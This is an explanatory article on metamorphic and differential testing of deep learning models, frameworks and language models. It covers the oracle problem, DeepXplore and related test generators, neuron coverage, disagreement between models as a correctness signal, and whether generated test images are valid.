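# Metamorphic and differential testing of deep learning models and frameworks

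## How can a neural network be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Metamorphic testing and differential testing can find faults in software when nobody has the correct answers to compare its outputs with. In metamorphic testing, a tester runs one program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two or more programs built for the same job and checks whether their outputs differ. Both methods were first developed for ordinary software such as compilers and numerical routines. Since about 2017, researchers have applied them to deep neural networks, to the libraries and compilers that run those networks, and to language models.

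### The oracle problem

Every software test needs a way to decide whether an output is right, which testers call a test oracle. Sometimes the oracle is trivial, since anybody can see whether a program has put a list of names in order. When there is no such easy check, it is hard to tell correct behaviour from incorrect for a given input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls this the test oracle problem.

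Developers of a network that steers a car from camera images can score it on recorded driving, because each frame comes with the angle at which the human driver held the wheel. A new photo of a wet bend at dusk has no recorded angle, and a good driver could not supply a single right answer, because several slightly different angles would all keep the car in its lane. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), a study of three networks that predict steering angles, also notes that there is usually no single correct angle.

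People can label photos and sentences by hand, but a language model may fail on one phrasing and succeed on the next. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) therefore argues that real confidence often takes millions of test inputs, far more than anyone will pay people to label. Wanting an oracle for a learned system is also somewhat circular. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) quotes an old remark by Davis and Weyuker that nobody would need to write such programs if they already knew the correct answer.

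### Metamorphic relations

A tester who cannot say what the answer to one input should be can often say how the answers to two inputs should compare. The sine function is the usual small example. Suppose a program returns 0.9438 for the sine of 1.234 (in radians). Few people could say offhand whether that is right. But the sine curve is symmetric about π/2, so

sin(π − x) = sin x

for every x. The tester therefore runs the program again on π − 1.234, which is about 1.9076. If the program returns 0.9438 a second time, it has passed. If it returns 0.9421, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, and the tester knows this without knowing the true value of either. (The comparison has to allow for rounding, since a computer stores π to a limited number of digits.)

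Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as an implication. For a function f and two or more inputs, a metamorphic relation is

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)), \quad n \ge 2$$

If the inputs satisfy the input relation R_i, the outputs must satisfy the output relation R_o. For the sine program, R_i is x₂ = π − x₁ and R_o is f(x₁) = f(x₂). The source input is 1.234, and the follow-up input, which the tester derived from it, is 1.9076. A violation is a pair of inputs that satisfies R_i but whose outputs do not satisfy R_o.

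The output relation can be something other than equality. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field, gives the example of a database query that returns every record meeting at least one of several conditions. If the tester drops one condition, the new results must be a subset of the old ones. Some relations also do not split neatly into a relation between inputs and a relation between outputs. Suppose a program returns a shortest path from a to b that passes through c. The shortest distances from a to c and from c to b must then add up to the distance from a to b, but the tester cannot choose c until the program has returned the first path. By definition, a metamorphic relation must involve more than one input. The rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1 is true and useful, but it is not a metamorphic relation because it concerns one input at a time.

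*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method as a way to get more use out of test cases that a program had already passed. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment on a faulty sine program that gave the right answer for all five angles whose sines people remember from school (0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2). The experiment used ten relations to build follow-up inputs from those angles, and twenty-five of the fifty combinations of angle and relation produced a violation. The rule sin(π − x) = sin x exposed the fault from two of the five angles, an identity linking three angles exposed it from all five, and the rule that sine repeats every 2π never exposed it. A program can therefore satisfy a true relation every time and still be wrong.

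### Differential testing

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes the second method, drawing on experience with compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions) at the computer maker DIGITAL. The tester generates millions of random C programs, compiles each one with several C compilers, and runs the compiled versions. If the results differ, or one compiler crashes or never finishes, the tester has found a possible bug. The other compilers serve as the oracle, so the method uses computer time in place of the human effort of working out what each program should print.

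A difference is only a possible bug, though. The C standard leaves some choices to compiler writers, so two compilers can disagree and both be correct. Rounding also causes harmless differences, so McKeeman's generated programs printed only a few digits of each decimal number to hide them.

Differential testing and metamorphic testing are similar enough that people confuse them. In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues distinguish them by noting that differential testing runs the same input on different programs. Metamorphic testing needs only one program, so a company can use it even when it has just one model that does the job.

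### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. One popular choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. In a steering network, the first layer takes in pixel values and the last one produces an angle. Tian and colleagues write a small network of this kind as σ(θ⁽²⁾ · σ(θ⁽¹⁾ · x)), where x is the input, each θ is a layer's set of weights, and σ is the activation function.

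Programmers choose the number and arrangement of a neural network's layers, but training sets the weights. Training uses a gradient, which is a list of numbers giving how fast a quantity changes as each thing it depends on changes. The gradient of the network's error on labelled examples shows which way to move each weight to make the error a little smaller. The computer moves the weights and repeats this many times. A tester can also hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. For an image, this gradient shows which pixels to change, and in which direction, to shift the output the most.

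A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. It gives each category a score, usually scaled so that the scores add up to 1, and picks the category with the highest score. People call that top score the network's confidence, but it can be high even when the answer is wrong. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) shows an image classifier that gives a score of 0.882 to a plainly wrong label.

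### Invariance tests and directional tests

Two kinds of metamorphic test are common for neural networks. In an invariance test, the output must stay the same. For example, adding the same constant to every pixel value brightens the photo of the wet bend, but the steering angle should change little or not at all. In a directional test, the output must change in a stated direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which named the two types in language testing, adds the sentence "You are lame." to the end of a tweet addressed to an airline. A program that rates how positive a text is should not rate the longer tweet as more positive than the original.

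Neither test needs labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run both on unlabeled airline tweets. In November 2019, they tested three commercial sentiment services. When they swapped one place name for another, which should not change the sentiment, Google's service changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases, Amazon's in 14.8% and Microsoft's in 7.0%. Adding a negative phrase raised Google's sentiment score by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

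Such figures depend on the tester being right about the correct answer for the altered input. For an invariance test, the correct answer must stay the same, a condition known as label preservation. Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a request for new flight routes clearly meets this condition. But a deliberate misspelling may produce a word with a different meaning, and if the network then changes its answer, the violation is a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues describe false alarms as rare in traditional software testing but prevalent in machine learning. When Cho and colleagues manually checked 937 violations by language models, about 60% were real faults.

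### What changes when the program is learned

The sine relation follows from the definition of sine, and Chen and colleagues require any relation to be deducible in this way from the algorithm under test. The expectation that a car should keep the same steering angle when the sun goes behind a cloud is reasonable within limits, but it can't be deduced from a definition of driving.

So testers of learned systems usually attach a tolerance. In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026), for instance, one kind of relation for a model f and a patient's record x reads

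f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε

Here φ(x) might be the same record with the patient ten years older, and f might estimate the risk of dying in hospital. The estimate should not fall by more than ε, an amount small enough for the tester to ignore. There is no clearly right way to choose ε. Tian and colleagues found the same difficulty with steering angles, where a tight limit flags harmless variations and a loose one misses real errors. Some researchers no longer use only pass and fail. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that stand in for physics simulations, adds separate verdicts for a relation applied outside the conditions where it holds, for differences that may be due to numerical tolerance, and for inconclusive results.

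A second difficulty is that a single violation does not necessarily reveal a bug in a learned model, even when the relation is beyond dispute. If a sine program breaks its relation once, beyond rounding, it has a bug. But an image classifier that labels 95% of photos correctly gets one in twenty wrong, and some of those errors will show up as violations. Dwarakanath and colleagues point out that a tester cannot file a bug report over one obvious misclassification, because nobody expected the classifier to be right every time. Testers therefore report failure rates for learned models over many inputs, like the ones for the sentiment services, and someone then has to judge what rate is too high.

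Repairing a neural network also differs from repairing an ordinary program. The 1998 report by Chen and colleagues contains a faulty binary search, a routine that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place but misses the neighbouring 18 and 40. The code has "mid+2" where it should have "mid+1", so changing one character fixes it. A network that steers wrongly in fog has no single faulty line to correct. Terragni notes that the cause of a language model's violation may lie somewhere among billions of parameters (the weights), set by data that the tester never saw. The remedy may be more training, which can also change the network's answers to other inputs, or a filter around the model, which leaves the fault in place.

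### Model faults and framework faults

Yet a lot of ordinary code surrounds a network. A framework is the software that builds and runs neural networks. Frameworks include libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and the compilers that turn a network into fast machine instructions. According to Zhang and colleagues, bugs can occur in the training data, in the learning program that a developer writes, and in the framework. Bad data and a badly designed learning program affect the weights, so a tester sees them as wrong behaviour that the trained model has learned. A framework bug is an ordinary programming error that somebody can find and correct in the code.

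A coding error and inadequate training data can look identical, because either may cause a model to mislabel a photo. Dwarakanath and colleagues complain that developers almost always blame the data and collect more of it, which wastes effort if the code is at fault. They recommend ruling out coding errors first, and do so using relations that follow from the mathematics of the learning method.

One of their tests uses a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to recognise handwritten digits in images of 8 by 8 pixels. The test shuffles the 64 pixel positions in the same way in every training and test image, then retrains the classifier. People can't read the shuffled digits, but the classifier compares images only through sums over all the pixels, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. Each test image must therefore get the same label as before, with the same score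 to within one part in a million. If it doesn't, the code has a bug that more data can't fix. To see how well such relations work, the researchers planted bugs in this program and in a deep image classifier written in TensorFlow. The relations caught 71% of them.

Framework testing can use exact metamorphic relations because mathematics defines what each library operation should compute. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (Mu et al., 2025) gives the example f(x) = −f(−x), which functions such as sine must satisfy for every x. A single violation too large to be rounding error is enough to justify a bug report. In a trained model, a single violation might be one of the errors its developers had already accepted.

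## What does it show when two networks disagree?

Testers can check C compilers against one another because the compilers all have to follow the same written standard. Neural networks trained for the same job have no such standard, but a tester can still compare their answers. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) did this with fifteen networks in *DeepXplore*. Their program, also called DeepXplore, starts from an input that several networks classify alike and alters it until one of them gives a different answer. Pei and colleagues count each such input as an error found. These inputs often do reveal errors, but the disagreement alone doesn't prove it.

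### How DeepXplore makes networks disagree

Pei and colleagues explain DeepXplore with two networks that sort images into cars and faces. The networks learned from different data, so their rules are similar but not identical. The search starts from a seed input, here a photo of a red car that both networks classify as a car. DeepXplore changes the pixels little by little to keep one network's confidence in "car" high while lowering the other's. Eventually one network still classifies the picture as a car while the other classifies it as a face.

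DeepXplore finds the direction by gradient ascent. It holds the weights fixed and repeatedly moves the input a small step along the gradient of a score, which raises the score. The tester needs access to the internals of every network, so this is called white-box testing.

Suppose that every network puts the seed x in class c. DeepXplore picks one network at random, F_j, and tries to raise

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]$$

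where F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence that x belongs to class c. Say that two networks both give the red car a confidence of 0.9, and that λ1 is 1. The score starts at 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If a change to the image leaves one network at 0.85 and takes the other down to 0.45, the score rises to 0.4, and the second network now favours "face".

The full objective has one more term:

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

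Here n is a neuron that no test input has activated so far, and f_n(x) is its output. DeepXplore picks such a neuron at random on each step, so the search also tries to activate parts of the networks that earlier tests did not. After each step, it checks whether F_j's answer differs from the other networks'. If so, it stores the altered input and moves on to the next seed.

Four settings control the search. A larger λ1 gives more weight to lowering the chosen network's confidence relative to keeping the other networks' predictions unchanged. λ2 sets the weight given to activating idle neurons relative to producing disagreement. The step size s sets how far the input moves at each step. If s is too large, the search can jump back and forth around a peak, and if it is too small, the search needs many more steps. A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds the threshold t. For images,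 Pei and colleagues used λ1 = 1, λ2 = 0.1, s = 10 and t = 0.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs pushes above the threshold at least once. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

$$NC(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \mid \exists x \in T,\ f_\theta(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

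where T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons, and f_θ(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The formula printed in 2017 has ∀, "for all", in its place. This must be a slip, since it would count only the neurons that every input activates, and adding a test could then never raise the coverage. In the small network that Pei and colleagues draw for the red car, the photo activates five of eight neurons, so the coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%.

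Neuron coverage is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. Code coverage is a poor measure of how well a network has been tested, because almost any input runs all the code. Ten random inputs ran every line for each of the fifteen networks, but activated at most 34% of the neurons in any of them (at an activation threshold of t = 0.75).

Pei and colleagues added the coverage term because a search for disagreements alone might keep finding variants of one failure. They tested its effect on 2,000 images of handwritten digits. In the first of three runs, raising the term's weight, λ2, from 0 to 1 increased the average distance between the altered images and their seeds, summed over pixels, from 237.9 to 283.3. Coverage rose only from 69.4% to 70.6%, and the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. The term therefore increased variety, at least by that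 measure, though Yang and colleagues doubt that higher coverage produces better tests.

### Limits on what the search may change

Without limits, gradient ascent can produce images that no camera would take. Pei and colleagues therefore adjust the gradient before each step so that the input stays realistic. For images, they used three kinds of change:

- DeepXplore can brighten or darken the whole picture by adding the same amount to every pixel.
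- It can alter a single small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens.
- It can add many tiny dark patches, which imitate dirt on the lens.

Malware detectors need different rules. An Android app's manifest lists the permissions it requests and the components it contains. DeepXplore may add entries to the manifest, but it may not remove any or change the app's code, so the altered app should still do everything the original did. For PDF files, the search follows separate restrictions on how each feature may change.

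The choice of seed inputs also affects what the search finds. Pei and colleagues told the testing company Foretellix that they had also tried starting from random inputs. The search still found disagreements, but the inputs it generated did not look like real images.

### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets: handwritten digits, photographs, road images from a car's windshield, PDF files and Android apps. For each network they drew 2,000 seeds at random from the test data. DeepXplore needed less than a second per disagreement on average, on a laptop, and found these numbers:

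| Dataset | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,073 | 1,968 | 827 |
| Photographs | 1,969 | 1,976 | 1,996 |
| Road images | 1,720 | 1,866 | 1,930 |
| PDF files | 1,103 | 789 | 1,253 |
| Android apps | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Some of the cases are plainly errors. One driving network correctly steered left on a bend, but steered to the right, into the guardrail, when DeepXplore slightly darkened the image. A detector classified a malicious Android app as harmless after DeepXplore added entries to the app's manifest, including one for Bluetooth.

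The altered inputs were also useful for training. Pei and colleagues added 100 of them to the 60,000 original training images and trained three digit-recognition networks for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with the same number of randomly selected images or adversarial images (inputs with tiny changes designed to fool a network). The often-quoted gain of "up to 3%" is therefore relative to other ways of adding data, and it comes from small networks on an easy task.

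In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a digit network, one on clean data and the other on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled 1. They searched for images that the clean network classified as 9 and the other as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to these. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. The researchers knew the cause of any disagreement in advance because the two copies differed only in their training data. Testers seldom know the cause in advance when they compare networks from different developers.

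### From disagreement to error

When an input has exactly one right answer, a disagreement between two networks shows that at least one of them is wrong. The Android case meets this condition because malware with an extra manifest entry is still malware, but driving does not always meet it. Foretellix's 2017 blog post *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* points out that a car can sometimes turn either left or right, and that two good driving networks may differ slightly over when it is safe to start a turn. The search can also create an input with no single right answer. If it changes the pixels until the picture is half car and half face, neither answer is a mistake. This is more likely than with ordinary photos because the search deliberately moves towards inputs that are hard for the networks to separate.

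Even when an input has one right answer, the tester still has to work out which network gave it. Foretellix notes that testers ordinarily compare a program with a reference that people mostly trust, but no such network exists here. Pei and colleagues label inputs for retraining by majority vote, explicitly assuming that the answer most networks give is more likely to be correct.

When networks disagree on an input that DeepXplore generates, the majority vote is weaker evidence of the correct class than it seems. DeepXplore starts with a seed that all the networks put in class c, then changes it to push one network away from c while keeping the others there. When the search works as designed, the majority's answer is therefore the one that every network gave to the seed. That answer is right if the networks classified the seed correctly and the change did not alter what the picture shows.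 But if three networks all mistake a photo of a van for a car, and the search darkens the photo until one of them classifies it as a van, the majority outvotes the only network that is right.

Pei and colleagues write of thousands of "incorrect corner case behaviors" in their abstract, but in their conclusion they describe the search as maximising "potentially erroneous behaviors". The second phrase better describes a disagreement that nobody has examined yet.

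### Why the counts are so high

The three digit networks classify more than 98% of ordinary test digits correctly, yet DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements from 2,000 seeds. Both figures can be true because DeepXplore alters the seeds to cause disagreements. Every classifier has a decision boundary, the border in the space of possible inputs where its answer switches from one class to another. Two networks trained separately almost never have exactly the same boundary. They disagree on inputs that lie between their boundaries, and gradient ascent moves the seeds toward that region.

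Pei and colleagues tested how alike two networks must be before DeepXplore's search fails. They trained variants of one small digit network and counted the steps to a first disagreement, averaged over 100 seeds. The search took about 257 steps when the training sets differed by 10,000 of the 60,000 images, and about 616 when they differed by 100. It failed, stopping after 1,000 steps, only when the sets differed by a single image. So DeepXplore can find disagreements between very similar networks, and a disagreement doesn't show that either network is a poor classifier. A later version of *DeepXplore* also warns that the search cannot guarantee the absence of errors, so a failed search doesn't show that a network is sound.

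The count also depends on how long the search runs. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGAN*, compared pairs of image classifiers with similar accuracy. Their tool needs no access to the inside of the classifiers. It uses an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic new images, and varies the generator's input to find pictures on which the two classifiers differ. One pair of digit classifiers, 99.26% and 99.50% accurate, disagreed on 82 of the 10,000 ordinary test images. An hour's search found about 5,000 disagreements for the same pair, and three hours found more than 10,000. (People who checked samples of DiffGAN's digits rejected roughly 9 to 20% of them as invalid, depending on the pair.)

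The number of disagreements found also depends on what the search aims for. For the same pair of classifiers of small colour photos, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found 14,538 disagreements when they searched only for variety, 80,700 when they searched for both variety and disagreement, and 109,146 when they searched only for disagreement.

The 82 disagreements on ordinary images are better evidence of how the classifiers behave in use, because nobody searched for them. The classifiers made 74 and 50 errors on the 10,000 images, 124 in total. Each disagreement includes at least one error, so the disagreements account for at least 82 of these. That leaves at most 42 errors, so the classifiers gave the same wrong answer on at most 21 images.

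*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* goes further and uses disagreement to estimate an error rate. According to *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), if two networks of the same design have each learned their training data perfectly, the rate at which they disagree on fresh, unlabelled data nearly equals their error rate. The condition is calibration, which here means that the share of networks giving an answer matches how often that answer is correct. Take photos that 80% of such networks classify as cars and 20% as faces. If the networks are calibrated, 80% of those photos really show cars. Two networks picked at random then disagree with probability

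2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

One network picked at random is wrong if it answers "face" for a car or "car" for a face, which has probability

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

The two rates are the same, and nobody needed a label to measure the first.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when a tester would want the error estimate. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and a tester who has labels can measure the error rate directly. The estimate is probably most useful on data similar to the training data. It does not apply to inputs that a search selected because the networks disagree on them.

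### Comparing a network with itself

DeepXplore needs at least two networks for the same job, but a tester may have only one. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) works with a single network. It makes a change to an image that is too small to see, then compares the network's answers before and after. If the answers differ, Guo and colleagues conclude that at least one of them is wrong. They describe this as differential testing, but by the distinction Chen and colleagues draw between differential and metamorphic testing, it is metamorphic, and specifically an invariance test.

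DLFuzz also climbs a gradient. Its objective is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i$$

where c is the network's confidence in its original answer, the c_i are its confidences in the k next most likely classes, and the n_i are the outputs of m neurons that the search is trying to activate. Guo and colleagues used k = 4 and m = 10. Raising the objective makes the runners-up more likely and the original answer less so. When a changed image raises neuron coverage enough and is still very close to the original, DLFuzz keeps it as a new starting point. It can therefore get several failures out of one image.

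Guo and colleagues tested DLFuzz on six of DeepXplore's networks, three for digits and three for photographs, with 20 images each. DLFuzz produced 366 images that changed a network's answer. On average, it produced 339% more than DeepXplore and altered the images about 90% less. Some of the difference in number arises because DeepXplore can get only one disagreement per seed image when it leaves each seed after the first success. On one digit network, it got 20 disagreements from 20 seeds, while DLFuzz got 47.

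The size of the changes is a more meaningful difference. Guo and colleagues looked through all 366 images and found none whose content had changed, so they can safely conclude that one answer must be wrong. DeepXplore can darken a whole road or cover part of it, which is closer to what happens to a real camera. But a larger change is also more likely to alter the right answer, and other networks' agreement on the old answer is only weak evidence that it is still right.

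### Disagreement between current models

Most users of a large language model can't compute its gradients, and its answers are text rather than classes. Testers can still give several models the same request and compare the replies. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this with twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs, with no caveats.

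A language model scored each reply from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The measure of disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores for the value on which the models differed more. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues then tested whether disagreement pointed to faults by comparing the replies of five OpenAI models with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Three language models judged each reply, and the majority decided whether it passed. At least one of the five models failed on 23.9% of a random sample of the requests, and on 82.1% of the requests that strongly divided the OpenAI models. Disagreement was therefore a good guide to where to look for faults, although all five models passed on the other 17.9% of the divisive requests despite answering differently.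 When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, for example, every model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways of staying safe.

The judges were also an imperfect oracle. Any two agreed on roughly 70% of replies, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues traced much of this disagreement to the Model Spec, which in places contradicts itself or can be read in more than one way. All five models failed together on 5.1% of the requests on which they disagreed, compared with 1.1% of random requests, and the researchers take such cases as a sign that the Model Spec needs repair.

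Disagreement is better evidence about correctness when the questions have definite answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method in which the tester gives the first model's answer to a second model and measures how improbable each word or piece of a word is under the second model. High improbability suggests a wrong answer. On exam questions, trivia and school mathematics, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. The method produces a score rather than a right-or-wrong judgment, so a tester who has time to check only some of the answers can use it to choose which ones.

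*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), on testing many models on a single application, describes a migration task in which the testers accepted a translation that was silently wrong. They discovered the error only when they tried a second model to save money and it gave a different result on the same unit of work. They now store every model's result for every unit, so they can look up disagreements without running anything again. They treat each disagreement as a reason to check the unit by stronger means, since two different results may both be acceptable. They warn that agreement is weak evidence that a result is correct, because the models share training data.

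## Are the generated test images valid?

Some testing tools alter an image until a network changes its answer, then report a failure. This assumes that the correct answer has stayed the same, which testers can check by showing the altered images to people. Riccio and Tonella (2022) did this for five tools in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. On photos of house numbers, on average only 38% of the images that people could recognise still showed the original digit.

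### Validity, label preservation and realism

An ordinary program can reject bad input, such as by raising an error when asked for the square root of a negative number. An image classifier accepts any grid of pixels of the right size, so an animal classifier given a photo of a car will still name an animal. Riccio and Tonella therefore call an image valid if a person who knows the task can confidently give it one of the task's labels.

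A valid image can still be a bad test if its correct label has changed. Suppose a tool alters a photo of the house number 5 until a classifier labels it 1. The tool has found a real mistake only if people still see a 5. If the picture has become an unreadable smear, it is invalid, and we learn little about the classifier from its label. If the picture clearly shows a 1, it is valid, but the classifier is right and the reported failure is a false alarm.

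Realism, meaning whether a camera could have produced the image, is separate from validity. A digitally altered photo of a dog may look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. Riccio and Tonella make this distinction but asked people only about validity and labels.

### What people saw in the images

Of the five tools, DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, like DiffGAN, use a generative network, which builds each image from a short list of numbers called the latent vector. Sinvad alters the latent vector, and Feature Perturbations alters what the network's first layers compute from it. DeepJanus converts a digit into curves, moves the curves' control points, and redraws the digit.

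Riccio and Tonella ran the tools on handwritten digits, on house numbers cropped from street photos, and on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories. Every search started from an image of a 5, or of a pizza for ImageNet. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each of the two digit tasks and 20 for ImageNet. They did not run DeepJanus on ImageNet because they found no good way to represent complex photos as curves.

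They then recruited 220 crowd workers. Two workers labelled each image and could answer that it showed nothing belonging to the task. The researchers discarded images on which the two disagreed. In this table, "valid" is the share of the remaining images that workers recognised, and "label kept" is the share of those valid images that still showed the original class.

| Tool | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
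|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

People recognised most of the images but often saw a different label from the intended one. In the clearest case, Sinvad's house numbers, the two assessors agreed on 74 of the 100 images and recognised 67 of them as house numbers, but they saw the intended 5 in only about six. Across all five tools, people confirmed roughly 114 of the 500 reported house-number failures as real mistakes and disagreed about another 134.

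Riccio and Tonella used a version of DeepXplore that attacks a single network, so the DeepXplore row applies to its image changes and not to its cross-network check.

The ImageNet figures are based on very few images. Sinvad's 60% is six valid images out of ten, after excluding another ten on which the assessors disagreed. The house-number photos are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits, and people labelled only the generated images. Some of the apparent label changes may therefore come from photos that people would have misread before any alteration.

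### Why a search collects changed labels

A search for misclassified images tends to select images whose correct label has changed. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 random alterations to pictures of a 5. Of the altered pictures, 900 still show a 5 and 100 show a different digit. The classifier reads 98% of digits correctly.

The classifier misreads 18 of the 900 altered pictures that still show a 5, and these are real mistakes. It also correctly reads 98 of the 100 pictures that now show a different digit, but the tool counts any answer other than 5 as a failure, so it reports all 98. Assume that the classifier reads the other two as fives, so the tool does not report them. Only 18 of the 116 reported failures, or about 16%, are real, even though 90% of the altered pictures still show a 5.

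With a weaker classifier that reads 90% of digits correctly, the same pictures give 90 real mistakes and 90 false alarms, so half the reports are real. False alarms therefore make up a larger share of the reports when the classifier is better. Riccio and Tonella had earlier found, similarly, that failure-causing images were more likely to be invalid when the search targeted a high-quality classifier.

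Most tools do not alter pictures at random, and guidance probably makes the effect stronger. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, guide their search with the score

$$fitness(x) = \sigma_{expected}(x) - \max_{i \neq expected} \sigma_i(x)$$

where σ_i(x) is the classifier's confidence that image x belongs to class i. The search keeps the images with the lowest scores, varies them, and stops at the first negative score, which means that another class has overtaken the expected one. Confusing the classifier about a 5 lowers the score, but so does gradually redrawing the 5 as a 6. Nothing in the formula distinguishes the two.

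### Autoencoders as automatic validators

Showing every image to people is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the check with an autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses an image into a latent vector while the other rebuilds the image from it. Training on the classifier's own training images makes the rebuilt copies as close as possible to the originals. A common measure of the remaining difference is the reconstruction error,

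$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}(x[c][i,j] - x'[c][i,j])^2$$

which is the average squared difference between image x and its copy x′ over all W × H pixels and C colour channels. The autoencoder copies familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a validator rejects images with a large error.

It is hard to decide how large an error is too large. SelfOracle, built in Stocco and Calzana's *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) to warn a self-driving car of unfamiliar conditions, sets the threshold using only ordinary images. It fits a statistical curve to their errors, and the tester picks an acceptable rate of false alarms. At a rate of 1%, the threshold is the error that only 1% of ordinary images should exceed.

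The other validator, DAIV, comes from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021). Its autoencoder outputs a range of likely values for each pixel, and DAIV scores an image by how probable it is under those ranges. DAIV also needs a set of images that clearly do not belong, such as pictures of clothes when the task is reading digits. The threshold is the score that best separates these images from valid ones.

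Dola and colleagues used this method to check images generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, and classified 42% of them as invalid on average. They also found that invalid images inflate neuron coverage. On one small digit network, 100 valid DeepXplore images activated 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 81%.

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with their crowd workers and found 78% agreement on average, but with large errors in both directions. People recognised 81% of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, but each validator accepted only 35%. The digits in the training data have pure black backgrounds, so an autoencoder poorly reproduces a digit with faint grey noise, while people ignore the noise. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people unanimously accepted, so the 42% figure is probably too high, at least for digits. Yet both validators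 accepted all 18 of the DeepXplore digits that people could not recognise.

On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, including the six that people had rejected. ImageNet photos contain so many textures and shapes that an autoencoder trained on them can reconstruct almost any picture from them. Some of Sinvad's images were incoherent patchworks of these textures and shapes, which people rejected but the validators accepted. The validators agreed with people on 87% of the images, but a validator that labeled every image valid would have scored the same.

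Neither validator checks whether an image still matches its label. If a tool turns a 5 into a neat 1, the new image looks like any other house number, and the autoencoder copies it easily. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers. Scores that compare an altered image with its original can also miss a changed label, because a short extra stroke can turn a 5 into a 6 while leaving the two pictures very similar. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) used such a score to measure how natural the images from four tools looked.

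### Small changes, filters and unusual images

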